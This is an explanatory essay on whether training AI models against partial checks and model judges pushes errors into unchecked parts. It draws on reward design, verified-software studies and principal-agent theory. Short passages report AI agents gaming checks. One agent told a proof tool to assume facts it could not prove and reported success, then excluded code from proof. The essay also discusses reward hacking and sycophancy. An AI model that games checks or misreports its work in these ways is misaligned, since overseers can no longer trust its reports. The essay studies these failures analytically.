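# Errors migrating to the unchecked parts of partially verified AI outputs

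## What is a partially verified output, and how is it scored?

A partially verified output is work by an AI model that a program can test in some places but not in others. Much of what people ask language models for is like this, including data analyses, research summaries, scientific write-ups, and long factual answers. Developers improve models by automatically scoring many thousands of their outputs at a time. They must either find some way to score the parts a program cannot test or leave those parts unscored.

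Suppose a retail chain gives a model the weekly sales of 200 stores, 80 of which ran a discount, and asks whether the discount raised sales. The model writes and runs some code, then returns a report. A program can confirm that the code runs and that its estimate, a 12% rise, matches a figure an analyst worked out beforehand. The report also states that "the discount caused the rise", and no program can confirm that this is justified. Store managers chose whether to run the discount. If the managers who expected a strong season were the ones who signed up, part of the 12% is due to the season, but the code prints the same estimate whether the discount caused all of the rise or only some of it.

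The causal claim is the report's interpretation of its numbers. Caveats state what limits a result, such as the fact that the stores were self-selected. Framing is what the summary puts first, stresses or leaves out. A report could get the estimate, the causal claim and the caveat right and still open with a finding nobody asked about, such as northern stores outselling southern ones.

How the developer scores the report sorts its contents into parts.

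| Content of the discount report | What scores it | Part |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | A program executes it | Checked |
| The estimate is 12% | A program compares it with the analyst's figure | Checked |
| "The discount caused the rise" (interpretation) | A second language model grades it | Judged |
| The stores chose themselves (caveat) | A second language model grades it | Judged |
| Which finding the summary stresses (framing) | A second language model grades it | Judged |
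| Why the analysis dropped nine stores with missing weeks | Nothing | Unscored |

The judged and unscored parts together make up the unchecked parts. Whether a sentence is judged or unscored depends on the scoring set-up, so the explanation for the nine dropped stores would become judged if the developer told the grading model to grade it. Unscored parts can be large. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a data-analytics agent that answers questions by querying a database. On open-ended questions, a language model grades the agent three times, and the reward is the fraction of verdicts that count the task as resolved. The grader evaluates the sequence of queries but not the final written response, so the prose that a user would read doesn't affect the reward.

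A check can also cover less than it appears to. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a data-analysis agent that must tie each basic claim to a variable in its code. The software rejects a claim if its variable does not exist. In their words, this enforces "provenance, not semantic truth". In the store example, the agent could tie the sentence "the discount caused a 12% rise" to the variable holding 0.12, and the software would accept it. A judge or a human auditor must still decide whether the sentence describes the variable fairly.

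### Checks, reference answers, judges and rubrics

A programmatic check is code that takes an output and returns a score by a fixed rule. Lambert gives two examples in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. In the first, a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, and the check extracts the final number from its response and compares it with 77, the reference answer (a correct result stored in advance). In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the check runs it on inputs whose results are known. The second task needs no single reference text, since many different programs pass the same tests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, programmatic checks are attractive because they return the same score every time, instantly and almost for free.

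A language model can compare an output with a reference answer when a program can't. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on questions whose answers are often descriptive. Exact matching fails on descriptions, so they had a small language model decide whether each answer was correct. When a reference answer determines what is correct, the content still belongs to the checked part, but the model can make mistakes in the comparison.

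A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. The developer writes instructions ("give 1 if the report's causal claim is justified, 0 if not"), and the judge returns a grade. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a grading service that the company is now retiring, recommends model judges "when code falls short". A reward model is a related kind of network, which developers train on human preferences to return a number for any response. The discount report's causal claim may have no stored answer to compare against, in which case the grade depends on the judge's own reading.

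Developers usually give the judge a rubric, which breaks a vague question about quality into a list of weighted criteria. In the definition that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, each prompt has its own list, a positive weight marks something the response should do, a negative weight marks a fault, and the judge decides for each criterion whether it holds. A rubric for the discount report might look like this:

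- 5 points if the report claims no more than a comparison of self-selected stores can support
- 3 points if it tells the reader that managers chose whether to join
- 2 points if the summary opens with the answer to the question the chain asked

Rubrics can mix checkable and uncheckable criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls image tasks "partially verifiable" when a program can test the final answer but not every step or detail leading to it. In the paper's method, a language model copies the value relevant to each checkable criterion from the response, and code compares it with a target that the model never sees. A judge scores each remaining criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

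They also forbid treating a model's verdict as a deterministic check just because code processes it. For example, a developer could ask a model "is the causal claim justified?" and have code confirm that the answer equals "yes". The code is deterministic, but this is still a judge because all the uncertainty is in the model's verdict.

### Two ways a score shapes what users get

The method that takes fewer resources is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes several drafts for the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Lambert points out that this doesn't change the underlying model. A variant called rejection sampling also trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring drafts.

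Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which is called the policy. Lambert summarizes the procedure as a cycle of sampling many answers to many questions, adjusting the model's parameters to make the good answers more probable, and repeating. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. The policy receives only the score, with no explanation of what made an answer good.

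Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using scores from an automatic check of the outcome. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term, recalls that the team first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They changed the name because a task can be checkable without having a single stored correct answer, as with the Fibonacci function. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use the method successfully at scale, and the rest of the industry followed.

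### Hybrid rewards

RLVR alone has nothing to offer the sentence about causes. A hybrid reward adds the missing piece by combining the program's check with a judge's score. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

R = w × C + (1 − w) × J

Here C is the result of the check, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail; J is the judge's score, between 0 and 1; and w is the weight given to the check. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this form for image questions, with a final-answer score in place of C and a rubric score in place of J. Setting w to 1 gives plain RLVR.

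Take two versions of the discount report, both with the correct 12%. Version A explains that managers chose whether to join and that the data therefore do not settle the cause, but it opens with a paragraph on regional sales. On the rubric above it earns 8 points of 10, so J is 0.8. Version B opens with "the discount caused a 12% rise" and never mentions how the stores came to join. It earns only the 2 points for framing, so J is 0.2. With w at one half:

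- Version A: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9
- Version B: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The check alone would give both reports a score of 1. Best-of-several selection would then choose between them at random, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose members all score the same. With the hybrid reward, selection picks A, and training makes reports like A more likely and reports like B less likely. This depends on the judge reading both reports correctly.

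The weight determines how much a high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. A version C that gives the estimate as 21% instead of 12%, in otherwise faultless prose that earns the full 10 points, would score 0.5 at w = 0.5 and come last. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to predict how computer environments such as a terminal respond to commands. They gave the rubric nine times the weight of the rule-based check, which they describe as an "objective anchor" against inflated judge scores. At that weight, version C would come first with 0.9, ahead of version A with 0.82, despite its wrong estimate.

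Some developers avoid this by using the check as a gate. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sort the answers to a math problem by whether they pass the check, then use a reward model to rank them only within each group. With both range settings at 0.1, failing answers score between −0.1 and 0.1 and passing answers score between 0.9 and 1.1, so version C can never score above A or B because of good prose. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero when a response fails any criterion they marked as essential.

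### Why developers use them

Programs that check answers tend to reject right ones, while models that score answers tend to accept wrong ones. Tao and colleagues compared several graders on 750 responses to math problems with awkward answer formats. The strictest program accepted only 0.3% of wrong answers but recognized only about 10% of right ones. A reward model on its most lenient setting recognized 92% of right answers but accepted 46% of wrong ones. A better-written program recognized 68% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so some of the strict program's rigidity was due to bad engineering. These results come from math problems, which have right answers that a program can look for.

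Data analysis tasks often have no reference answer. *DeepAnalyze* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a hybrid reward for its data-science agent because so many of the agent's tasks are open-ended. Where a reference answer exists, the reward averages a correctness check with a score for the quality of the agent's working. For open-ended research reports, it averages three things: a score for the report's usefulness, richness, soundness, interpretability and readability; the number of steps the agent took, up to ten; and the share of those steps that succeeded. None of the three compares the report's figures with a reference. A discount report produced in ten error-free steps would receive two thirds of the maximum reward whether its estimate was 12% or 21%, and the remaining third would depend on the score for the written report.

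Jin and colleagues were instead worried that a score for the final answer doesn't show whether the conclusion was well supported or lucky. Their reward adds up the share of code steps that run, a verifier model's score for each inference (+1 if the conclusion follows from its premises, −0.5 if it does not), and a judge's rubric score for the final answer and its supporting evidence. In the store example, the step from "sales rose 12%" to "the discount caused it" would get its own score.

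Scientific work can also be only partly checked by a program. A program can rerun an analysis or compare a measured value with a known one, but it cannot test whether the value supports the hypothesis. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies rubrics to medical and science prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, treats rubric scores as a complement to automatic checks, useful even when a correct answer is available.

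In long factual answers, the part that can be checked is often a citation or another surface feature. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes a system that writes research reports, where a hallucinated citation sets a score to zero and a model judge grades the quality of the writing. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) pairs a judge's rubric score with a deterministic measure of how many words from the system's intermediate notes reappear in the final answer. This measure rewards use of the notes, so a false statement copied from them counts as much as a true one.

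All these designs train models or select whole outputs using a score that tests only part of each output. Does this move errors into the unchecked parts? That could mean that those parts contain a larger share of all errors, that their error rate rises, or that more errors go uncaught. And when developers add a model judge to the program's check, does the total number of errors fall, or do the errors move to where they are harder to find?

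## What would count as errors migrating?

"Errors migrate" can describe four different outcomes, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. In the discount report, suppose the estimate is checked and the causal claim is not, and a developer optimizes a model until its estimates are always right.

- A composition effect: the causal claims make up a larger share of the remaining errors, but only because the wrong estimates are gone. The claims themselves are no worse than before.
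- Relocation: the causal claims are wrong more often than before, as a result of optimizing the estimates.
- Spillover: the causal claims are wrong less often, as a result of the same optimization. A model that learns to inspect its data more carefully might also notice that managers chose whether to join.
- A rise in undetected errors: more errors get past both the graders and the reader, whichever part they are in.

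Relocation and spillover exclude each other, but undetected errors can rise alongside any of the other three.

### The four outcomes in numbers

Suppose that before optimization 30% of reports have a wrong estimate and 20% have a wrong causal claim. If a report can have at most one error of each kind, there are 0.50 errors per report, 40% of them in the unchecked part. No grader filters the reports before they reach the reader, who catches 90% of the wrong estimates and 30% of the wrong causal claims. The reader therefore misses 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 wrong estimates and 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 wrong causal claims per report, for a total of 0.17 undetected errors.

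Optimization then removes every wrong estimate. The table gives four possibilities for the causal claims, assuming the reader catches the same fraction of errors as before.

| Causal claims wrong | Errors per report | Share in the unchecked part | Undetected errors per report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (before) | 0.50 | 40% | 0.17 | |
| 10% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.07 | Spillover |
| 20% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.14 | Composition effect only |
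| 35% | 0.35 | 100% | 0.245 | Relocation, total error falls |
| 55% | 0.55 | 100% | 0.385 | Relocation, total error rises |

After optimization, the unchecked share of errors is 100% in every row, including the one where the causal claims are wrong half as often as before. So a developer can't tell whether training made the interpretation worse just from learning that all the remaining errors are there. In the 20% case, no errors migrated, and both total and undetected errors fell.

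In the 35% case, total error falls by 30%, so a developer who counts every error would call the training a success. But undetected errors, which are the ones the chain will act on, rise from 0.17 to 0.245 per report.

### Where the verdict changes

Write c and u for the error rates of the checked and unchecked parts before optimization, and c′ and u′ for the rates afterwards. Total error rises when the unchecked part gains more errors than the checked part loses:

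u′ − u > c − c′

Here the checked part loses 0.30, so the break-even point is 0.20 + 0.30 = 50%. For undetected errors, each side has to be multiplied by the fraction that the reader misses:

0.7 × (u′ − u) > 0.1 × (c − c′)

The right-hand side is 0.03, which puts the break-even point at 0.20 + 0.03/0.7, or about 24%. A rise of just over four percentage points in the unchecked part's error rate therefore cancels the benefit. The break-even point is so much lower because the reader was already catching nine in ten wrong estimates, so removing all the wrong estimates prevents only 0.03 undetected errors per report. One extra wrong causal claim adds as many undetected errors, on average, as seven wrong estimates.

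All of this assumes that the reader stays equally alert. A reader who has stopped finding wrong numbers might well become less suspicious of the prose, and undetected errors would then rise without any relocation. If 20% of the causal claims are still wrong but the reader now catches fewer than 15% of those, undetected errors exceed 0.17 per report (0.85 × 0.20).

Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. A wrong estimate might lead the chain to order too much stock, while a wrong causal claim might lead it to extend a useless discount to the other 120 stores. If a wrong causal claim does three times as much harm as a wrong estimate, total harm in the 35% case rises from 0.30 + 3 × 0.20 = 0.90 to 3 × 0.35 = 1.05, even though the number of errors falls.

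Weighting can also reverse the conclusion in the other direction. If an undetected wrong estimate does five times as much harm as an undetected wrong causal claim, the harm from undetected errors falls from 5 × 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.29 to 0.245, even though undetected errors became more common. Harm falls whenever this ratio is above 3.5. The weights depend on what the reader does with the report, so they can't be derived from error counts.

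### Verified software and the composition effect

Formal verification of software provides a well-documented case of the composition effect. A verified program comes with a machine-checked mathematical proof that it meets a specification, a precise description of what it should do. The proof is an unusually strong check, but it covers only the specified properties and the proved code.

CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it alongside ten other compilers. Their tool generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, ran them and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output disagreed with the majority had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers.

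Six bugs found in CompCert silently produced wrong code, and all six were in its unverified front end. One made compiled programs treat −1 as larger than 1. Two more bugs arose because the specification of the PowerPC processor set no limit on the size of a certain number. There were also a handful of crashes.

Every wrong-code bug the team found in CompCert came from outside what the proofs covered, so the unproved parts look bad when measured by their share of the bugs. But the team found no bugs in CompCert's optimization stages after about six years of processor time, while every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages. This result is more convincing because they had tuned their tool to find bugs there. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports by extending the proofs to some of the front-end code.

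The pattern held for the following decade. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) found in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that none of the known problems were in the verified parts, and that CompCert releases had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. Most of the bugs were in the last stage, which expands and prints the processor's instructions. They attribute these bugs to tedious code that nobody had tested systematically, a common problem in software without proofs.

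Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at three systems in which several computers must keep shared data consistent. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified core to the network and the disk
- 2 in specifications
- 3 in the verification tools

In one shim-layer bug, a server assumed that the operating system would deliver each request in one piece, and it crashed when a request arrived in several. One of the specification bugs was subtler. The system contained code to stop it from executing the same request twice, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. (The system's developers disagreed that this was a bug, because they understood the guarantee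 differently.)

The proofs mainly covered the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree, and the team found no bugs in them. In a sample of 555 reported bugs from four unverified systems, only 12, or about 2%, were protocol bugs, so finding none among 16 bugs would not be surprising even without proofs. The better evidence that the proofs worked is that the team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. The team also warns against comparing the bug counts of the verified and unverified systems, because the verified ones were research prototypes and the unverified ones were large products with many more features.

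People wrote the software in these projects, and no optimizer adjusted the unverified code to score better with the verifier. Nor did anyone measure how many bugs the unverified code would have had if the code around it had not been verified. The studies show how an unchecked part can come to hold all the known errors while the total stays low, but they can't show whether checking one part makes another worse.

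AI agents now write verified software too, and its bugs follow a similar pattern. Ten agents built a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved, in the proof language Lean, that decompressing its output returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer stripped out the proofs and had another agent attack the code with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct. It also found a way to crash the program through its archive parser, which nobody had verified.

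Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes something closer to optimization. His agents wrote security software and revised it until a proof tool accepted all 49,280 facts it had to prove. Yet in one program an agent had swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. The proofs passed because no one had specified the formula, and the two sides even appeared to connect. The error appeared only when an independent program failed to decrypt the first message. Philipp did not compare these agents with agents that worked without the proof tool, so the agent might have made this error anyway.

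Another episode comes closer to a literal migration. An agent that couldn't prove certain facts told the tool to assume them, then reported success. This moved the facts from the checked part to the unchecked part. The assumed facts may still have been true, so the number of errors may not have changed, but the tool could no longer catch any errors among them. Philipp noticed this on review and banned the practice. The agent then began excluding whole sections of code from proof instead.

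### What a study must measure

Criminologists face a similar problem when police target crime in one area, because offenders might move to the next. They call a rise in crime elsewhere displacement, which corresponds to relocation, and a fall elsewhere diffusion of benefits, which corresponds to spillover. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports a review of 102 evaluations that looked for such effects 572 times. Displacement appeared in 26% of these examinations and diffusion in 27%. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison of sizes, displacement to nearby places tended to be smaller than the original reduction, much as total error still falls in the 35% case. The researchers may have missed some displacement, because offenders can switch to crimes that people rarely report.

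Language models' errors don't have motives, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages from them, but the method of measurement is useful. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* introduces a quotient that relates the change in a surrounding zone to the change in the target area. By its reasoning, a scheme can have displaced crime only if crime fell in the target area. Likewise, if the estimates in the discount reports did not improve, worse causal claims would need another explanation, such as training that damaged the model generally. In the 35% case, the checked part loses 0.30 errors per report and the unchecked part gains 0.15, which is one new error for every two removed.

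*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) is an example of direct measurement. It studied a British programme that paid family doctors for meeting quality targets, and compared the quality of care with what earlier trends predicted. After one year, the median rewarded measure was 6.1 percentage points above its trend, and the median of 19 measures that were never rewarded was exactly on trend. After three years, the unrewarded measures were 1.9 points below trend.

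This is only limited evidence of relocation. By the third year the median gain on the rewarded measures had shrunk to 0.7 points, so little improvement remained that could have come at the expense of other care. The data also come from doctors' records, so a change in recording is hard to separate from a change in care. Still, the researchers had the trend as well as absolute levels of unrewarded quality from before and after. Without the trend, they could have mistaken a measure that was already improving for spillover.

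For AI outputs, the central measurement is the absolute error rate in the unchecked parts before and after optimization, on the same prompts and by the same standard. The auditor must be a person or system whose verdicts were never used in training, and shouldn't know which version wrote which report. If the developer trained the policy with a hybrid reward, that reward's model judge is unsuitable, because the policy has learned to raise the judge's score and may have done so without getting more claims right. The auditor should also count a missing caveat as an error, because otherwise a policy could lower its error rate just by writing less.

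To attribute a change to the check, researchers also need a comparison policy, such as one trained on the same prompts for equally long but without a reward for the checked part. This policy serves as a baseline, as the earlier trend does in the study of doctors. To find out whether undetected errors rose, researchers need to measure how many errors real readers catch in both versions. This is harder because someone must first find the errors that the readers missed.

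The audit also has to be large. With separate random samples of reports from before and after, and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 135 reports in each sample would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong causal claims from 20% to 35%. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 24%, the level at which undetected errors are as common as before, each sample would need nearly 1,500 reports. An audit with 150 reports in each sample could easily find no significant change in the causal claims even though undetected errors had increased.

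## Why might optimization push mistakes into the unchecked parts?

Economists have long studied a version of this problem, in which an employer who pays for one part of a job may get more of that part and less of the rest. If a policy responds to its reward roughly as a worker responds to pay, then rewarding correct estimates could lead to worse causal claims.

### The multitask argument

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the argument its standard form. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. When a job has several parts, a bonus can change how workers divide their attention among them as well as how hard they work. Earlier theories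 left out the effect on attention because they gave the worker only one task.

Whether the opponents are right depends on how the two kinds of teaching interact. They are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, for example because both need the same lesson hour. They are complements if effort on one makes the other easier, for example because students who read fluently are easier to teach to reason. Suppose the school can measure basic skills but not thinking skills, and the teacher doesn't mind a risky income. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus then reduces to:

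bonus = B₁ − B₂ × s

B₁ is the value of one more unit of effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of one more unit on thinking skills, and s is how much thinking-skills effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of basic-skills effort. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best bonus for basic skills is 0.5 when s is 0.5 and 1.5 when s is −0.5. The bonus is higher when s is negative because the tasks are then complements, so rewarding basic skills also improves thinking skills, which are unmeasured. When s is positive, rewarding basic skills harms thinking skills.

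They also show that a fixed wage can be best even when a good measure exists. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether he is courteous and attentive to detail, and the job is worthless to her without those qualities. The contractor will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them. On a fixed wage he follows the homeowner's instructions, but any bonus for finishing on time draws all his attention to speed. This extreme result requires the two uses of his attention to be perfect substitutes.

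Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the argument to AI by comparing a reward function to an incomplete contract, which specifies what an employer will pay for in some circumstances but not in others. The developer of a self-driving car can easily reward a fast arrival but would find it hard to reward making room for other drivers, so it may be better to reward speed less than the developer could. They note that, unlike an employee, an AI system has no prior interests for the reward to overcome, so a conflict arises only because the stated reward differs from what the developer wants. They offer this as an analogy and did not test it by training a system.

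They also borrow an example in which time is not the problem. Mechanics paid for each completed repair have a reason to tell customers about faults that do not exist, because a false diagnosis brings in more paid work, even though an honest one might take no longer. Something similar could happen in the discount report if leaving out nine awkward stores made the estimate match the analyst's figure. The unexplained exclusion would then be an error in the unscored part that directly helps the report pass the check.

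The rest of the analogy holds only if a language model also has a limited resource. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) interprets a model's budget as the amount of computation it may use to answer. In a report with a length limit, words are limited too. Unlike the limit on a worker's attention, both of these limits are settings that a developer can raise.

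### Rewards that omit attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that optimizing an incomplete reward can eventually leave people worse off than at the start. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so they can't all rise without limit. The system keeps changing the world in ways that increase its reward.

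By their first theorem, if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to earn more reward. The second theorem gives conditions under which the total value to people falls below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

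Their example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each of these gets a score, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, and no score can fall below zero. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. A system rewarded only for the first two could pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which has the highest possible total of 20, and then continue to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1. A developer who measured total value halfway through would have seen only an increase.

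This result compares the outcome with the starting point, so it bears directly on relocation. However, the theorems assume that more of a rewarded attribute always earns more reward, which isn't true of a pass/fail check. Once the estimate in the discount report reliably matches the analyst's 12%, further work on it earns no more reward, so the check no longer draws resources away from the caveats. The theorems also keep the resource constraint fixed, whereas training may teach a policy to do more with the same number of words.

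Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the system to hold every attribute that the reward omits at its current level. Any gain in a suitably designed reward would then be a real gain, but they acknowledge that this is hard when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. The second is for the developer to keep revising the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. For data-analysis reports, this would mean auditing the unchecked parts during training and changing the rubric when caveats start to disappear. The guarantee for this second remedy holds only if the system never wastes resources and changes slowly compared with how often the developer revises the reward.

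### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the multitask model to AI systems trained on a score. Their main result, Proposition 1, rests on four axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as the accuracy of the estimate and the soundness of the causal claim.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
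- The way the policy divides its effort responds to the evaluation.
- The policy's total effort is finite.

Each dimension has a true weight w, which is how much the developer values it. Each scored dimension also has a reward weight r. The alignment gap λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the policy's behavior follows the score rather than the developer's values. Together these give each dimension an effective weight:

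- Scored dimension: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w
- Unscored dimension: (1 − λ) × w

Wang and Huang assume the policy behaves as if it were maximizing quality under these effective weights, though they do not claim that it literally performs this calculation. They propose estimating λ by comparing how a policy behaves when someone evaluates it and when nobody does.

According to Proposition 1, every unscored dimension gets at most as much effort as in the best possible allocation, and total value is lower than in that allocation. An unscored dimension keeps only a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, while every scored dimension keeps a larger fraction. If an unscored dimension got more effort than in the best allocation, every other dimension would too, and total effort would exceed the budget.

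Suppose a developer trains a policy on discount reports using only the check, which scores the estimate but not the causal claim. Let both parts have a true weight of 1, let the reward weight on the estimate be 1, and let λ be 0.5. The effective weights are then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the estimate and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the claim. Suppose also that quality is the square root of effort. At the policy's optimum, a little more effort adds the same weighted quality to either part, so effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight. The ratio is 1 to 0.25, so the policy puts 80% of its effort into the estimate and 20% into the claim, while the best split is 50/50.

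| | Effort on the estimate | Effort on the claim | Quality of the estimate | Quality of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, budget 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Trained policy, budget 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Trained policy, budget 3 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.77 |
| Even split, budget 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

With a budget of 1, total quality falls from 1.41 to 1.34, a loss of about 5%. The loss for the claim alone is 37%.

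Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight. Here it is 1 for the estimate and 0.5 for the claim. They propose calculating the index before releasing a system and monitoring the dimensions where it is lowest. They also use the index to explain sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If human raters can't reliably tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, a reward model trained on their ratings will give user satisfaction too much weight.

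For partially verified outputs, the index can't show whether the interpretation, the caveats or the framing will suffer most, because all unscored dimensions have the same index, 1 − λ. A dimension's index also has to be compared with the others, so the paper is wrong to say that a scored dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort. For example, if the reward weight on the estimate is 0.5 instead of 1, the estimate's index is 0.75, but it still gets 69% of the effort, more than its best share of 50%.

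### Does under-investment mean more errors?

Proposition 1 compares the trained policy with the best possible allocation, but the comparison that matters for relocation is with the policy before training. In the table, suppose the policy starts with an even split and a budget of 1, and training triples the budget while shifting the split to 80/20. The quality of the claim rises from 0.71 to 0.77. An even split of the larger budget would give 1.22, so the policy under-invests in the claim, as the proposition says, even though the claim has improved. With this split, the claim gets worse only if the new budget is below 2.5, since 20% of 2.5 is the original 0.5.

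Whether the improvement counts as spillover depends on what increased the budget. If training on the check taught the policy to do more work on each report, the improvement is spillover from the check. But if the developer raised the length limit at the same time, the fair comparison is with a policy that has the new limit and no reward for the estimate. If that policy had kept splitting its budget evenly, its claims would have reached 1.22, so the check made the claims worse than they would have been without it.

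The effect of training also depends on how the policy divided its effort beforehand, and the axioms don't imply that this initial split was a good one. If a policy initially put only 10% of its effort into the causal claim, moving to an 80/20 split would double that share, even with no increase in the budget.

The basic model also treats effort on one dimension as useless for the others. Wang and Huang briefly note that careful reasoning could improve accuracy and coherence at once, but they go too far in concluding that such correlations, as long as they are imperfect, weaken the distortion without eliminating it. Suppose each unit of effort on the estimate also does half a unit of work on the causal claim, because inspecting the data reveals how stores came to join. With a budget of 1, putting everything into the estimate gives qualities of 1 and 0.71, for a total of 1.71, while an even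 split gives 0.71 and 0.87, for a total of 1.57. Putting everything into the estimate is now the best allocation, and the trained policy does the same, so there is no under-investment. Relocation can still occur without under-investment, and the reverse is also possible. If the policy had previously split its effort evenly, the quality of the claim would fall from 0.87 to 0.71.

The paper's second proposition concerns agents that use tools, and it relies on a fifth axiom. Each tool adds a dimension of quality (did the agent use it correctly?), and so do many pairs of tools (did the output of one suit the input of the other?). If every pair counts, ten tools give 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions. Evaluators are unlikely to keep up with this growth, so the covered fraction plausibly falls toward zero. Wang and Huang also conclude that distortion grows without bound, but this does not follow. In the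 same square-root example with 55 equally valuable dimensions, only one of which is scored, each unscored dimension gets 95% of its best share of effort, compared with 40% when there were two dimensions. The loss of total quality falls from 5% to under 1%, because optimizing for one score can't take much effort away from each of 54 other dimensions. A growing number of unscored dimensions does create a different problem, since ordinary errors have more places to go unnoticed.

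### What adding a judge changes

Wang and Huang argue that having a judge grade the whole report would not solve this problem, because even a sophisticated judge that returns a single number gives the policy only one dimension of feedback and leaves everything else uncontrolled.

The argument is mistaken because a score can be a single number and still depend on many qualities. In the argument's own model, the total value to the developer is a single number, and a policy that maximized it would reach the best allocation. If a judge's score rises with the soundness of the claim, the policy gains by making the claim sounder, even if the score also depends on ten other things. Combining everything into one number does make learning harder, because the policy needs many scored examples to learn which quality earned the points. The important question is whether the judge gives each quality the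 right weight.

Judges may also reward things that have no value to the reader, such as a confident tone that they mistake for soundness. The worked example can include this as a third dimension, called presentation, with a true weight of zero. (Wang and Huang require true weights to be positive, but the calculation works the same way.) The judge's score has the same total weight in the reward as the check, and λ stays at 0.5.

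| Reward | Effort on the estimate | Effort on a sound claim | Effort on presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Check plus a judge that rewards only soundness | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Check plus a judge that rewards soundness and presentation equally | 62% | 35% | 4% |
| The same judge, when presentation is five times as easy to produce | 32% | 18% | 50% |

In the third row, half of the judge's weight goes to something worthless, but the judge still raises effort on soundness from 20% to 35%. A judge can therefore be quite inaccurate and still help. In the last row, the only change is that the same effort produces five times as much presentation. The policy then puts half its effort into presentation, and less into soundness than it did with no judge. The last row may be more realistic for a language model, since a confident sentence about causes takes no more words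 than a careful one and requires no investigation.

Effort on presentation is also harmful if it makes an unsound claim more convincing, because readers then miss more errors even if the total number of errors doesn't rise.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that as systems become more capable and their outputs grow longer and more intricate, a judge of fixed ability covers less of what matters. Past some threshold, a policy may gain more from making its outputs hard to evaluate than from improving them. Wang and Huang have only a partial argument for this threshold and present it as an idea to test.

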